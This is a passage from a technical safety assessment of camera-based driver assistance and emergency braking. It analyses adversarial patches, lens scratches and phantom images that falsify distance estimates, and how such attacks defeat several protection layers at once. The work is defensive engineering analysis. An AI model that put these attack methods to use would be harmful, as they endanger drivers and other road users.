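But if AEB releases the brakes as soon as the TTC is back above the threshold, it slows the car in short bursts to about 45 mph. At that speed, AEB starts braking at a gap of 35 metres, the smallest the camera ever reports. Below that speed, AEB does not brake however close the car gets, and the collision happens with a speed difference of up to 15 mph.

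These calculations assume that the closing speed is correct and that the brakes respond instantly. In them, the deceived AEB does better in the faster, more dangerous approach, which few testers would expect. An analyst who tested only at 50 mph could credit a layer that fails every time at 40 mph.

### The motorway car

At 108 km/h, the first threshold is a TTC of 7.9 seconds. In the event on the attack sheet, if ACC does nothing, AEB starts braking 0.7 seconds after the vehicle ahead does if it uses the true gap, and 1.0 seconds after if it uses the camera's gap. Hard braking has to start within about 2.1 seconds, so this AEB prevents the crash even when the patch distorts the gap it uses.

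It can do so because its thresholds make it brake very early for a motorway. A car closing on a slower vehicle at 18 km/h would brake at 90% from 39 metres away, when its driver may be about to change lanes and overtake. The warning would also be too late to be useful, because for a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² it would come at a TTC of 6.8 seconds, when the car is already braking.

A manufacturer would probably choose a later trigger for motorway speeds. The second row of this table assumes one at a TTC of two seconds:

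| AEB starts to brake at | Start with the true gap | Start with the camera's gap |
|---|---|---|
| TTC of 7.9 s, the study's rule | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| TTC of 2 s, for illustration | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

With the later trigger, AEB brakes just in time if it uses the true gap, but too late if it uses the camera's estimate. In the second case, the car hits the vehicle ahead with a speed difference of about 25 km/h, compared with 62 km/h without braking. That reduction could well save a life, and the manufacturer can count it when estimating how severe the crash will be. But AEB can't be credited as an independent protection layer here, because it doesn't stop the accident sequence.

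AEB would start on time if the patch inflated the closing speed by the same 50%, because the two errors would cancel out.

### Where AEB gets its distance

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and adaptive cruise control (ACC) are often separate functions that share an input. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, report that most AEB systems combine camera and radar data and use the same detection of the lead vehicle as ACC. They name Tesla's Autopilot and Subaru's EyeSight as systems whose ACC relies on cameras. In a car without radar, AEB has little besides the cameras to measure the distance to the lead vehicle.

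In Chen and colleagues' simulations of the distance attack, AEB alone prevented all of the accidents when it had its own sensor but only 19% when it used the distance falsified by the attack.

A car with a radar may still have an AEB that depends on the camera. Berdich and Groza studied the service manual of a Hyundai Kona. In that car, the camera and the radar exchange data over a private network, and the radar's control unit contains the AEB function. With this arrangement, AEB could brake based on the radar's distance alone, or only after the camera confirms the obstacle. An assessor should ask the manufacturer which signal is used to calculate the TTC and what AEB does when the camera and the radar disagree.

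### Whether AEB is on while driver assistance is driving

Chen and colleagues say that some cars switch AEB off when driver assistance is on. They therefore consider a third arrangement with no AEB, in addition to one in which the attack also deceives AEB and one in which AEB is independent.

Whether a car running openpilot still has AEB can depend on the installation. openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features* says that the software replaces the factory adaptive cruise control on certain cars and adds its own forward collision warning to the factory one. It "should preserve" the other factory features, including AEB. However, according to an older list of compatible cars, disconnecting the Driver Support Unit disables AEB on some Toyotas. Owners disconnected it so that openpilot could control the car's speed. An assessor therefore has to check the particular model.

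The 2018 crash in Tempe is the best-known case of a missing layer. Uber's test car was a Volvo with factory-fitted AEB, but Uber had set it to turn off whenever Uber's own automated system was driving. An analyst who credited the AEB because it came with the car would have credited a layer whose PFD was 1.

Drivers can also switch AEB off. The *Collision Avoidance Assist* page of Tesla's owner's manual strongly recommends against doing so but explains how to disable AEB for the current drive. AEB's PFD is at least the share of drives on which it is off. If it is off on one drive in twenty, the PFD cannot be below 0.05, however good the sensors and brakes are.

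### The speeds and objects it covers

Tesla's AEB works from about 5 to 200 km/h, including motorway speeds, and is meant only for frontal collisions. It stops braking if the driver steers sharply or accelerates hard, or if the car no longer detects the object ahead. A patch that makes the vehicle ahead briefly vanish from the camera's output might therefore end braking that had already begun. OpenPilot can lose the vehicle even without such a patch. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, it no longer recognised a vehicle about two metres ahead and accelerated into it.

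The object also has to be a type that AEB recognises. In the dirty-road experiment, the Toyota Camry hit the cardboard boxes even though its factory AEB was available.

Legal requirements guarantee little about AEB performance at 108 km/h. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB in cars, requires the function to work against other cars at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The targets in its car-to-car tests stand still or move at 20 km/h. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the regulation even if its AEB did not work at motorway speeds.

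The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), goes further. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

- The car avoids a vehicle ahead in the same lane at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It brakes for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h).
- It detects pedestrians by day and in the dark, and brakes for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

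At the motorway car's 108 km/h, which is between the first two limits, the rule requires a car to brake but not to avoid the crash. The tests also use ordinary-looking targets, so passing them wouldn't show what AEB does behind a patched vehicle.

Manufacturers do not have to comply yet. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024, and most of them have until 1 September 2029 to meet it. Car makers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and that November it made small changes that clarify the warning signals and correct an error in one of the pedestrian tests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). An industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues report that the case has been on hold since that February.

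On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road.

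The reason for the delay is more useful to an assessor than the new date. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Cars on motorways travel at high speed, and at night they do so in low light.

The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. This would help if the radar failed. But a patch leaves every part of the car working, so AEB would have no malfunction to detect and would not alert the driver.

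### From crash statistics to a PFD

Most new cars in the United States already have AEB. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. This makes it possible to compare the crash records of cars with and without AEB. Studies by US insurers, and by a partnership of the government and car makers, have found that FCW and AEB together prevent about half of rear-end crashes.

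By this figure, half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened still happen with AEB, so its PFD is 0.5 and it reduces the risk by a factor of two. LOPA requires a factor of ten, so AEB would need a PFD of 0.1 and would have to prevent 90% of those crashes.

The figure understates AEB's effectiveness in some respects. It counts a crash as a failure even if AEB removed most of the car's speed before impact, and it includes older systems and cars whose drivers had switched AEB off. A modern AEB system with a good radar may do considerably better.

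In other respects, it is too generous. Some of the crashes were prevented because the warning made the driver brake, and the analyst has already counted the driver as a separate layer. Most importantly, the crashes had ordinary causes, with no patch hiding the true gap, so they don't show how well AEB works when it relies on the false distance. In the 40 mph calculation, AEB that relies on that distance has a PFD of 1 under attack, but a fleet of cars with it could still have an excellent crash record in ordinary driving.

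For the motorway car, the entry for AEB therefore depends mainly on which sensor AEB uses. If it uses the camera's distance estimate, the assessor should give it no credit unless tests with the patch show that it brakes early enough anyway. If it measures the gap with its own radar and is active while ACC and lane centring are on, the assessor can treat it as a candidate layer. But until someone tests it against this event, a PFD of 0.5 is more defensible than 0.1, and 0.5 is too high for LOPA credit.

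Testing AEB is easier than testing drivers, because repeated exposure changes a driver's response but not a car's. As with the drivers, 29 runs without a failure would be enough to support a PFD of 0.1. The car would follow a patched soft target at the speed and gap of the driver test, with driver assistance on. The runs would have to cover different light, weather, road surfaces and target vehicles, because 29 runs in the same conditions would mainly show that the car does the same thing each time.

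### Braking for something that isn't there

AEB can also cause crashes. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) analyses AEB on a driverless car, using a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as failed parts. The controller can fail to give a command that is needed, give one when it should not, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or too late. The accidents listed in the paper include one in which the braking itself hurts the passengers, although the car hits nothing.

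An analyst who credits AEB against the patch has considered only braking that is missing, late or too short. Unwanted braking needs a separate line in the analysis, because AEB is then the initiating event and cannot be the protection. On the motorway, the danger is being hit from behind. If the car brakes fully for an obstacle that doesn't exist, and a car with equally good brakes is one second behind, the following driver has one second to start braking. This is less than half the time the motorway driver has in the patch event, and the following driver may not know that the car in front has AEB.

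NHTSA has not yet determined how serious this is in ordinary traffic. Its November 2026 proposal asks for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

An attacker makes false braking easier to cause. If AEB relies on the camera, a printed or projected picture of a vehicle might be enough to trigger it. The picture may have to deceive the camera only briefly, as with a nonexistent traffic sign, whereas a patch meant to prevent braking has to deceive it for as long as the car is closing in. The attacker can also choose a place where traffic is dense and fast.

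Requiring the radar to confirm the obstacle would stop most such pictures from triggering AEB, since a picture on a flat surface gives the radar no vehicle to detect. But if AEB brakes only when both sensors agree, an attack that fools the camera can block braking that the radar alone would have started. Letting either sensor start the braking reduces the harm from the patch on the vehicle ahead but increases the harm from the picture. A manufacturer has to decide which attack concerns it more, and anyone crediting AEB as protection should state which rule the car uses.

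AEB might also override a driver who is doing the right thing. Chen and colleagues gave AEB the highest priority in their simulator. When they attacked the distance and the steering together, the simulated driver prevented 69% of accidents alone, but only 50% to 52% with AEB and OpenPilot's safety check added. They blame AEB for overriding the driver, but the driver and the safety check without AEB prevented only 38%. Adding AEB to those two improved the outcome, so the experiment gives little reason to deny AEB credit on this ground.

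Choosing the trigger involves the same trade-off between missed and unwanted braking. The study's early thresholds leave enough time to stop the motorway car even with a 50% error in the gap, but they would make the car brake hard behind slower vehicles that its driver was about to overtake. A trigger at a TTC of two seconds avoids most of this unwanted braking but leaves almost no time to spare. If a manufacturer moves the trigger earlier to earn credit against the patch, the assessor should ask for a new hazard analysis of unwanted braking.

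## Finding causes that defeat several layers at once

An analyst may multiply the PFDs of AEB and the driver only if nothing makes both fail together. ISO 26262's dependent failure analysis is meant to check this. It shows that the motorway car's layers share a great deal, but engineers using the usual checklists could complete it without considering an adversarial patch.

The car in this analysis has no radar. Its camera module finds the vehicle ahead, estimates the gap and passes the same figure to ACC, FCW and AEB.

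### The analysis in the order of Part 9

Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* begins with decomposition, so the first step is to find the claim that relies on independence. Suppose the manufacturer has an ASIL D requirement to brake before the gap becomes dangerous and splits it into two ASIL B requirements, one for ACC and one for AEB. If the two are not sufficiently independent, each inherits the initial ASIL (Sari and Reuss, 2019, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*), so ACC and AEB would both have to meet ASIL D.

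The next clause, on coexistence, concerns elements with different ASILs in one system. The certification company exida, using the 2011 edition, explains that "interference" here means a failure that spreads from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. If the camera module is QM and AEB has ASIL B, a wrong distance from the camera module that makes AEB brake late is interference. If the camera module were developed to ASIL B, the same error would no longer count as interference, because both elements would have the same ASIL, but AEB would still depend on the camera module and receive the same wrong distance.

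The dependent failure analysis then looks for cascading and common-cause failures. According to exida, these count against independence only if they make the car violate a safety goal (a top-level requirement from the hazard analysis). The motorway car has both kinds of failure. The wrong distance cascades from the camera module to AEB, and the patch is a common cause for ACC and AEB.

The last step, safety analyses, includes fault trees, which show how combinations of events lead to an accident. A tree for the motorway car might have one box for "ACC brakes too late" and another for "AEB brakes too late", and require both for a crash. Unless the analyst draws the wrong distance as a shared cause under both boxes, the calculation treats them as unrelated. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance Magazine, mentions evidence that analysts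 tend to believe events are independent when a tree shows them separately, even if the events are correlated. Werling and colleagues add that fault trees work with yes-or-no events, whereas performance problems often vary in degree, such as AEB braking 0.4 seconds late.

### Classes of coupling factor

A common-cause failure needs both a failure cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a paper on nuclear power plants. On the motorway, the patch is the cause and the shared camera is a coupling factor. The manufacturer does not control the patch, so the analysis has to focus on the coupling.

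Annex C of Part 9 offers a framework for finding such factors. It is guidance, not a requirement, and has seven classes:

| Class | Example in the motorway car |
|---|---|
| Shared resource | ACC and AEB run on the same processor and use the same brakes |
| Shared information input | ACC, FCW and AEB all receive the camera's distance |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | Heat upsets two control units at once |
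| Systematic coupling | One team builds both functions from the same faulty requirement |
| Components of identical type | Two cameras of the same model run the same network |
| Communication | AEB waits for a message from ACC that arrives late |
| Unintended interface | ACC's software overwrites memory that AEB uses |

The patch defeats this car through the shared information input. Once the manufacturer tries to remove that input, identical components and systematic coupling become important. A second camera of the same type, running the same network half a metre to the side, would see the same patch and probably make the same mistake. If the second camera runs a different network but both networks learned from the same images, the coupling is systematic.

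*DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, is a working checklist of this kind. Its entries on shared information inputs include a message that one software function sends to several others, which describes the camera's distance estimate. The checklist also covers development causes, such as using the same methods, the same people or people with the same social and cultural background, but only for projects that need diverse software because of a decomposition. Training data is not on the list, but users are asked to add any missing initiators.

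### Why a list of faults can miss the patch

An engineer could check every item on such a list and still leave out the adversarial patch. Eclipse S-CORE defines a safety-related message as trustworthy if it is not corrupted, repeated, lost, delayed, masqueraded or wrongly addressed. The message "45 metres" meets all of these conditions even though the distance is wrong.

The omission is easy to make because, in this vocabulary, a camera module that works as designed has not failed. Under the 2011 definitions, as exida sets them out, a common-cause event can come from outside the elements, but it must trigger a fault, meaning an abnormal condition, in several of them. The patch creates no such condition in the camera, the processor or the software.

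*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that machine learning needs no special failure analysis. It accepts that learned components have peculiar faults, for example in the training set, but argues that the existing recommendations still apply because these faults can only produce an incorrect output for some input, as ordinary software faults do. This is reasonable for a single component, since an analyst can enter "distance too long" as a failure mode without knowing how the network works. For two components, however, the analyst also needs to know whether they fail on the same inputs, which can't be determined from "an incorrect output for some input" alone.

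Other methods start from performance instead of faults. In 2019, Sari and Reuss proposed extending dependent failure analysis to technological shortcomings of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Werling and colleagues describe a method in which engineers list conditions that might affect each sensor channel, test which of them matter, and then model how the uncertainties in the scenario and the system depend on each other, a step they call "dependent performance analysis". In one of their examples, radar and lidar both tend to miss stationary objects because their algorithms cannot easily separate these objects from the background. In another, rain shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long stopping distances occur together. Even a weak influence belongs in the model if it affects several redundant channels. Werling and colleagues conclude that engineers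 can reduce such common factors, for example by using different sensor principles, but cannot eliminate them.

This method is much better suited to finding a shared weakness, but it too depends on somebody suggesting the condition, and it assumes that the condition has a range to test. In the researchers' example, four factors such as speed and rain each have a low and a high value, which gives 16 combinations and, with six repetitions, 96 test runs. A patch has no low and high value. A square of 100 by 100 black or white dots allows more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ patterns, nearly all of them harmless, so engineers would have to search for the harmful ones as an attacker does.

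### What the layers share

The table shows which parts each layer of the radarless car depends on. Command limits cap how hard the assistance system may brake, accelerate or steer.

| Layer | Camera | Network | Training data | Object tracker | Warning | Brake command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | – | Shared |
| AEB | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
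| FCW | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | – |
| Driver | – | Through trust | – | – | Shared | Shared |
| Command limits | – | – | – | – | – | Shared |

**Camera.** ACC, AEB and FCW all use the same image, so anything that alters it affects all three at once. An attacker can do this with a patch in the camera's view or by damaging the camera itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* optimised small scratches on a camera's protective cover. Bright light striking such a scratch produces a streak in the image, which made vehicles in recorded drives appear up to 36% farther away. With a 36% error, the motorway car would judge a vehicle 30 metres ahead to be about 41 metres away. The attacker needs access to the car only once, because the scratch stays. Giving AEB its own network would not help much, because that network would receive the same streaked image.

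A single network produces the distance that ACC, AEB and FCW all use, so if that distance is wrong, all three use the same wrong number. The network affects the driver indirectly, through the driver's trust in the automation.

**Training data.** If the training images contained no patched vehicles, none of the three functions has learned to handle one. This column adds nothing to the previous one for this car because there is only one network, but it would matter if AEB had its own.

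**Object tracker.** The three functions use the same track, which filters out brief errors but not a steady false gap. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AdvMTO*, where they inserted a traffic cone with deceptive colouring into recorded drives and tested BEVFormer, a camera-based detector that uses information from earlier frames. With the same current image, the detector lost the cone in 71% of cases when the earlier frames showed a normal cone, and in 86% when they also showed the deceptive one.

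Forward collision warning alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking issues its own warning as the first stage of its intervention. Both warnings, and the driver's response to them, depend on a time to collision calculated using the camera's distance estimate, so the second warning doesn't independently confirm the first.

In the brake command column, ACC, AEB and the driver all act through the same brakes, so a hydraulic leak could defeat every layer. The limits cap what ACC may request. The patch does not affect the brakes, so this column does not count against the layers in this event. The path of AEB's command still needs checking, because if it also passes through the 3.5 m/s² limit, AEB cannot brake hard enough to prevent the crash, even with the correct distance.

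The command limits are the only layer with no link to perception, but they don't help here because they stop commands that are too strong, and the patch makes ACC brake too weakly. They also aren't entirely independent of the driver, because they leave milder errors to the driver. An analyst who credits both the limits and the driver for a moderate error counts the driver twice.

If AEB braked on a radar's distance measurement alone, the first four cells in its row of the table would be empty. Giving AEB a second network using the same camera would change only the network cell and possibly the training data cell. How much this would help depends on whether both networks err on the same patch.

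### Why separately trained networks err on the same patch

An image made to mislead one network often misleads others the attacker had no access to, which researchers call transfer. A plausible explanation is that networks trained for the same task learn to rely on similar features, so a pattern that imitates or hides such a feature affects them all. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports transfer in both directions between YOLO-family detectors and Faster R-CNN, which works quite differently. It attributes the transfer within the YOLO family to shared architectural features.

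Attackers can also aim for transfer. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised each patch against several detectors at once, so that it would exploit what they had in common. Their results include three cases in which the patch was made with two detectors and tested on a third. The scores are mean average precision on a standard collection of photographs, with the patch added digitally to the objects:

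| Detector that the attacker did not use | Detectors used to make the patch | Score with a plain grey patch | Score with the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 56.9% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 and SSD | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN and SSD | 58.9% | 28.2% |

The grey patch covers the same area, so the difference comes from the pattern. YOLOv5 even did worse against the patch made without YOLOv5 than against the patch made with YOLOv5 and SSD (33.1%). Keeping the design of AEB's network secret would have given little protection in this experiment.

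Rates are higher for image classifiers, which only have to name what a picture shows. The main types are convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, and transformers, which compare all parts of it with each other:

- *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average success rate of 93.6% against networks of both types, for attacks built on a single transformer.
- In medical images, attacks transferred between transformers in 91% to 93% of cases and between convolutional networks in 72% to 82% (*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026)).
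- Attacks transferred from one convolutional network to another left the target with an accuracy of 9% in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). That paper also found that networks hardened by training on perturbed images are better starting points for attacks on other networks, including those of the other type.

These attacks change pixels directly, which a printed patch cannot do, and classifying an object is a different task from estimating its distance. The closest evidence on distance concerns stereo depth estimation, in which software compares images from two cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches built from a few basic patterns misled several stereo networks, including some that were not used in the search for the patches. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested a vehicle covered in a deceptive texture against Apollo,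 Baidu's open-source driving software. The car running Apollo kept its speed and lane and hit the vehicle from behind. Using two cameras therefore does not by itself protect against such attacks.

Attacks do not always transfer to other models or conditions. The texture in that study worked less well against RAFT-Stereo, a network that refines its depth estimate step by step. Patches made with low-resolution photographs usually perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). In the traffic-sign tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, attacks built on public detectors worked in only two of 30 combinations on commercial cars.

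A second network on the same camera may withstand a particular patch, but an attacker with several candidate patches needs only one that misleads both networks. The dependent failure analysis should therefore list the two networks as dependent until tests with patches optimised against both show otherwise.

### Attacks on sensor fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A flat patch does not change the vehicle's shape, so the lidar still measures the true distance to it. Whether that measurement helps depends on how the fusion network uses it.

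The experiment by Cui and colleagues separates the effects of colour and shape. They inserted the traffic cone into the camera images and lidar data of recorded drives and tried to hide it from two fusion detectors, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. Changing only the colours, which the lidar does not register, hid the cone from BEVFusion in 23% of cases and from DeepInteraction in 100%. When they also moved points on the cone's surface by up to 10 centimetres, the figure for BEVFusion rose to 81%.

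They then took the cone with both changes and fed its data to one sensor at a time. The scores are the detector's average confidence that there is a cone, and anything below 0.3 counted as hidden:

| Sensor that receives the deceptive cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction received correct lidar data in the second row and still failed almost completely to detect the cone. BEVFusion depended more on the lidar. Both detectors use the same two kinds of sensor, so an assessor can't infer from a parts list that a lidar or radar will correct the camera. Engineers could use the same substitution to test a motorway car with fusion by feeding in the patched image with the true radar data and checking which distance the system outputs.

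The figures themselves do not apply to that car. The attackers knew everything about each detector and made a separate cone for each. They inserted the cones digitally, so no real sensor recorded one. A traffic cone is also small and gives the lidar few points to measure, whereas a lorry's rear doors give it many.

Radar is more relevant to the motorway. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that attacks on the camera alone degraded camera-radar fusion for both object detection and depth estimation. Even the weakest setting, a vertical motion blur, reduced object detection performance by about 20%. These disturbances affect the whole image, so the results don't show what a patch on one vehicle would do.

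An attacker can also design an object to fool both camera and lidar. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) credits a 2021 study with the first physical attack of this kind, in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-lidar detector tested. A 2024 study used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together. But results against one generation of detectors may not carry over to the next. When Cui and colleagues adapted the 2021 method, their version hid a cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of cases but from BEVFusion in 3%.

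Some attacks need no physical object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false signals to the camera and the lidar. A shared clock is another weak point, because fusion has to match sensor data from the same instant. The survey cites an attack in which a one-frame lidar delay reduced 3D detection precision by 88.5%. The coupling table for any car with fusion should therefore include the shared clock.

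If ACC and AEB both use the fused distance, they share one input, however many sensors contribute to it. Radar counts as a separate source only for a function that can act on the radar measurement when it conflicts with the camera's.

### Splitting an ASIL between two learned channels

Several proposals would let manufacturers treat learned channels as redundant. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* suggests using three or more. ISO 26262 classes three or more simultaneous, independent hardware faults as a "safe fault", which needs no further protection, and the paper suggests that simultaneous errors in three learned components might qualify too. It requires the components to differ either in their inputs and functions, or in their models, training data and development teams. Each must also detect its own errors and stop its output.

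The idea has merit against ordinary errors, but the comparison with hardware does not hold for a patch, because three wrong distances caused by one patch are a single event. The attacked component would also keep producing output, because it has no error to detect. The paper acknowledges that each component may still need measures at the original ASIL against systematic failures.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, go further and place the redundancy inside a single network. A separate encoder for each type of sensor data converts it into a common numerical representation. The transformer combines these representations, and other parts of the network use the result. If one sensor fails, the others continue to supply data. The researchers compare the separate encoders to the independent elements of an ASIL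 decomposition, and the network's weighting of their outputs to voting.

The design could well help when a camera is dirty or disconnected, but it does not support a decomposition against a patch. The paper lists a depth map estimated from a camera image as one of the inputs, and a patch can falsify both the map and the image. The implementation it outlines projects the lidar data into the camera's view, merges it with the image, and then processes both with a single transformer. The parts that produce the final output also share one representation, so an error there reaches all of them. The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

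Better tests on ordinary images would not show whether two networks fail independently under attack. Suppose a manufacturer tests both networks on a million ordinary images, and each misjudges the gap in 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, both networks should misjudge about one image in common. Finding exactly one would be good evidence of independence on images like those in the test. But an attacker searches for an image that both networks misjudge, and the transfer results show that such images exist for many pairs of networks.

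Using sensors that work on different physical principles supports a claim of independence better than training the models differently. The ink in a printed patch does not change how long a radar signal takes to return, so a camera channel and a radar channel can plausibly be treated as independent against such a patch, provided that each can trigger the brakes without the other. The claim is weaker against an object shaped to deceive both sensors.

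Decomposition also requires each channel to meet the original requirement alone, which none of Werling and colleagues' three sensor channels could do. For the motorway car, an assessor should therefore reject a decomposition across two networks behind one camera. With a camera and a radar, the assessor may accept the independence claim for the printed patch if tests support it, but should lower the ASILs only if each channel also meets the original requirement alone.

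### How the driver depends on the camera

The driver's eyes are independent of the camera, but the table shows two links between the driver and the camera, one of which is the warning. Suppose FCW sounds at a TTC of four seconds. In the event on the attack sheet, it would sound 1.3 seconds after the vehicle ahead starts to brake if it used the true gap, and 1.7 seconds after if it used the camera's gap. Hard braking has to start within about 2.1 seconds, so the patch cuts the time left after the warning from 0.8 seconds to 0.4. In a study cited in the lane-centring analysis, disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds after a warning just to begin steering. A driver who relies on the warning might therefore brake in time with the true gap, but probably not with the false one.

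A late warning can do more harm than the delay alone would, because a driver who sees brake lights and hears no warning may conclude that the car has the situation under control.

The other link is the driver's trust in the system, which does not fit any of the seven classes well because no data passes from the network to the driver. Good performance makes drivers less ready to step in, so the network and the driver are most likely to fail together after a long period without problems. An attacker could extend that period by driving the patched vehicle steadily for ten minutes while the car follows smoothly at a one-second gap, giving the driver time to get used to the distance before the patched vehicle brakes.

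An assessor should record both links beside the driver's controllability class. The first link also affects the driver test, where the forward collision warning (FCW) must sound when the deceived camera would trigger it.

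## Measuring and calculating how often the layers fail together

The dependent failure analysis lists the links between the motorway car's layers, but an analyst also needs the probability that AEB and the driver both fail in the same event. Multiplying their PFDs gives that probability only if they fail independently, and even a small shared weakness can make the product badly wrong. In an example by Zio (2025), a system works as long as one of its parallel components does, and each component fails with a probability of 0.2. With fifteen independent components, the system's failure probability would be 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if they all use one power supply, which fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the system's failure probability can't be lower than 10⁻⁵, and the calculated figure is about 300,000 times too low.

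### Three attacks on a simulated car

Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, together with a simulated driver, an AEB and OpenPilot's command limits. The car approaches a slower vehicle at 50 mph, starting 60 or 230 metres behind it. There are six scenarios:

- The vehicle ahead keeps to 30 mph.
- It speeds up from 30 to 40 mph.
- It slows down from 40 to 30 mph.
- It brakes from 30 mph to a stop.
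- Another car cuts in from the next lane.
- The nearer of two vehicles ahead changes lanes, leaving the other one in front of the car.

The researchers tested six scenarios at two starting distances, for a total of 12 set-ups. For every combination of layers, they ran each set-up ten times per attack, which gave 120 runs per attack and 360 runs across the three attacks.

The gap attack adds 10 to 38 metres to the reported distance, the same range as in the AEB calculations. The lane attack changes the curvature of the planned path by 3% when the car drives over a patch on the road, and the mixed attack does both. The researchers wrote these errors directly into the network's output instead of printing a patch, so the results assume that the patch works and don't measure how often it would.

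The simulated driver follows fixed rules. It brakes hard 2.5 seconds after a warning, an unexpected acceleration, a car cutting in, a speed more than 10% above the limit, or a gap shorter than a car's length. It steers back to the centre of the lane after a lane departure warning or when the car gets too close to a line. These rules don't account for boredom or too much trust in the automation, so the experiment can't replace the driver tests required for a controllability class.

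Without any protection, every attacked run ended in an accident. This table gives the share of accidents that each combination of layers prevented:

| Layers switched on | Gap attack | Lane attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| AEB with the deceived input | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
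| Driver, limits and deceived AEB | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

For the gap attack, which sensor AEB uses matters most. AEB with its own sensor prevented every accident, including those that would have happened without the attack. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs with no attack, ten of them in the scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop.

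AEB also prevented about 40% of the accidents in the lane attack, although it can't steer. According to Chen and colleagues, the car was accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, and AEB stopped it before it left the lane. On an empty road, AEB would not have braked.

Road grip affects the driver and AEB at the same time. With normal grip, the driver, the limits and a deceived AEB prevented 51% of accidents in the gap attack and 47% in the lane attack. When the researchers reduced grip by three quarters, as on ice, those figures fell to 43% and 18%.

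### A faster driver

Chen and colleagues repeated the driver-only runs with reaction times from 1 to 3.5 seconds. These are the shares of accidents that the driver prevented:

| Reaction time | Gap attack | Lane attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

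A quick reaction helps most in the lane attack. In the gap attack, even a driver who reacts within one second crashes in almost half of the runs, so the main problem is more likely the simulated driver's need for a cue than slow reactions. When the gap is false, the warning may come late or never, and once the actual gap is shorter than a car's length, braking hardly helps. At a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver brakes in only 66% of the gap-attack runs.

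AEB's sensor affected how often the driver braked. With the command limits on, the driver braked in 52% of the gap-attack runs without AEB, in 43% when AEB used the attacked camera, and in 93% when AEB had its own sensor, probably because the collision warning then used the true gap. Giving AEB its own sensor may therefore improve the driver's PFD as well as its own, while leaving it on the camera may worsen both.

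### Comparing the product with the measured rate

The same data can be used to test LOPA's multiplication. If the layers fail independently and do not interfere with each other, the accident rate with both switched on should equal the product of their separate accident rates. In the gap attack, the driver and the command limits together fail in 55% of runs and a deceived AEB fails in 81%, so the product is 44%, compared with a measured rate of 49%.

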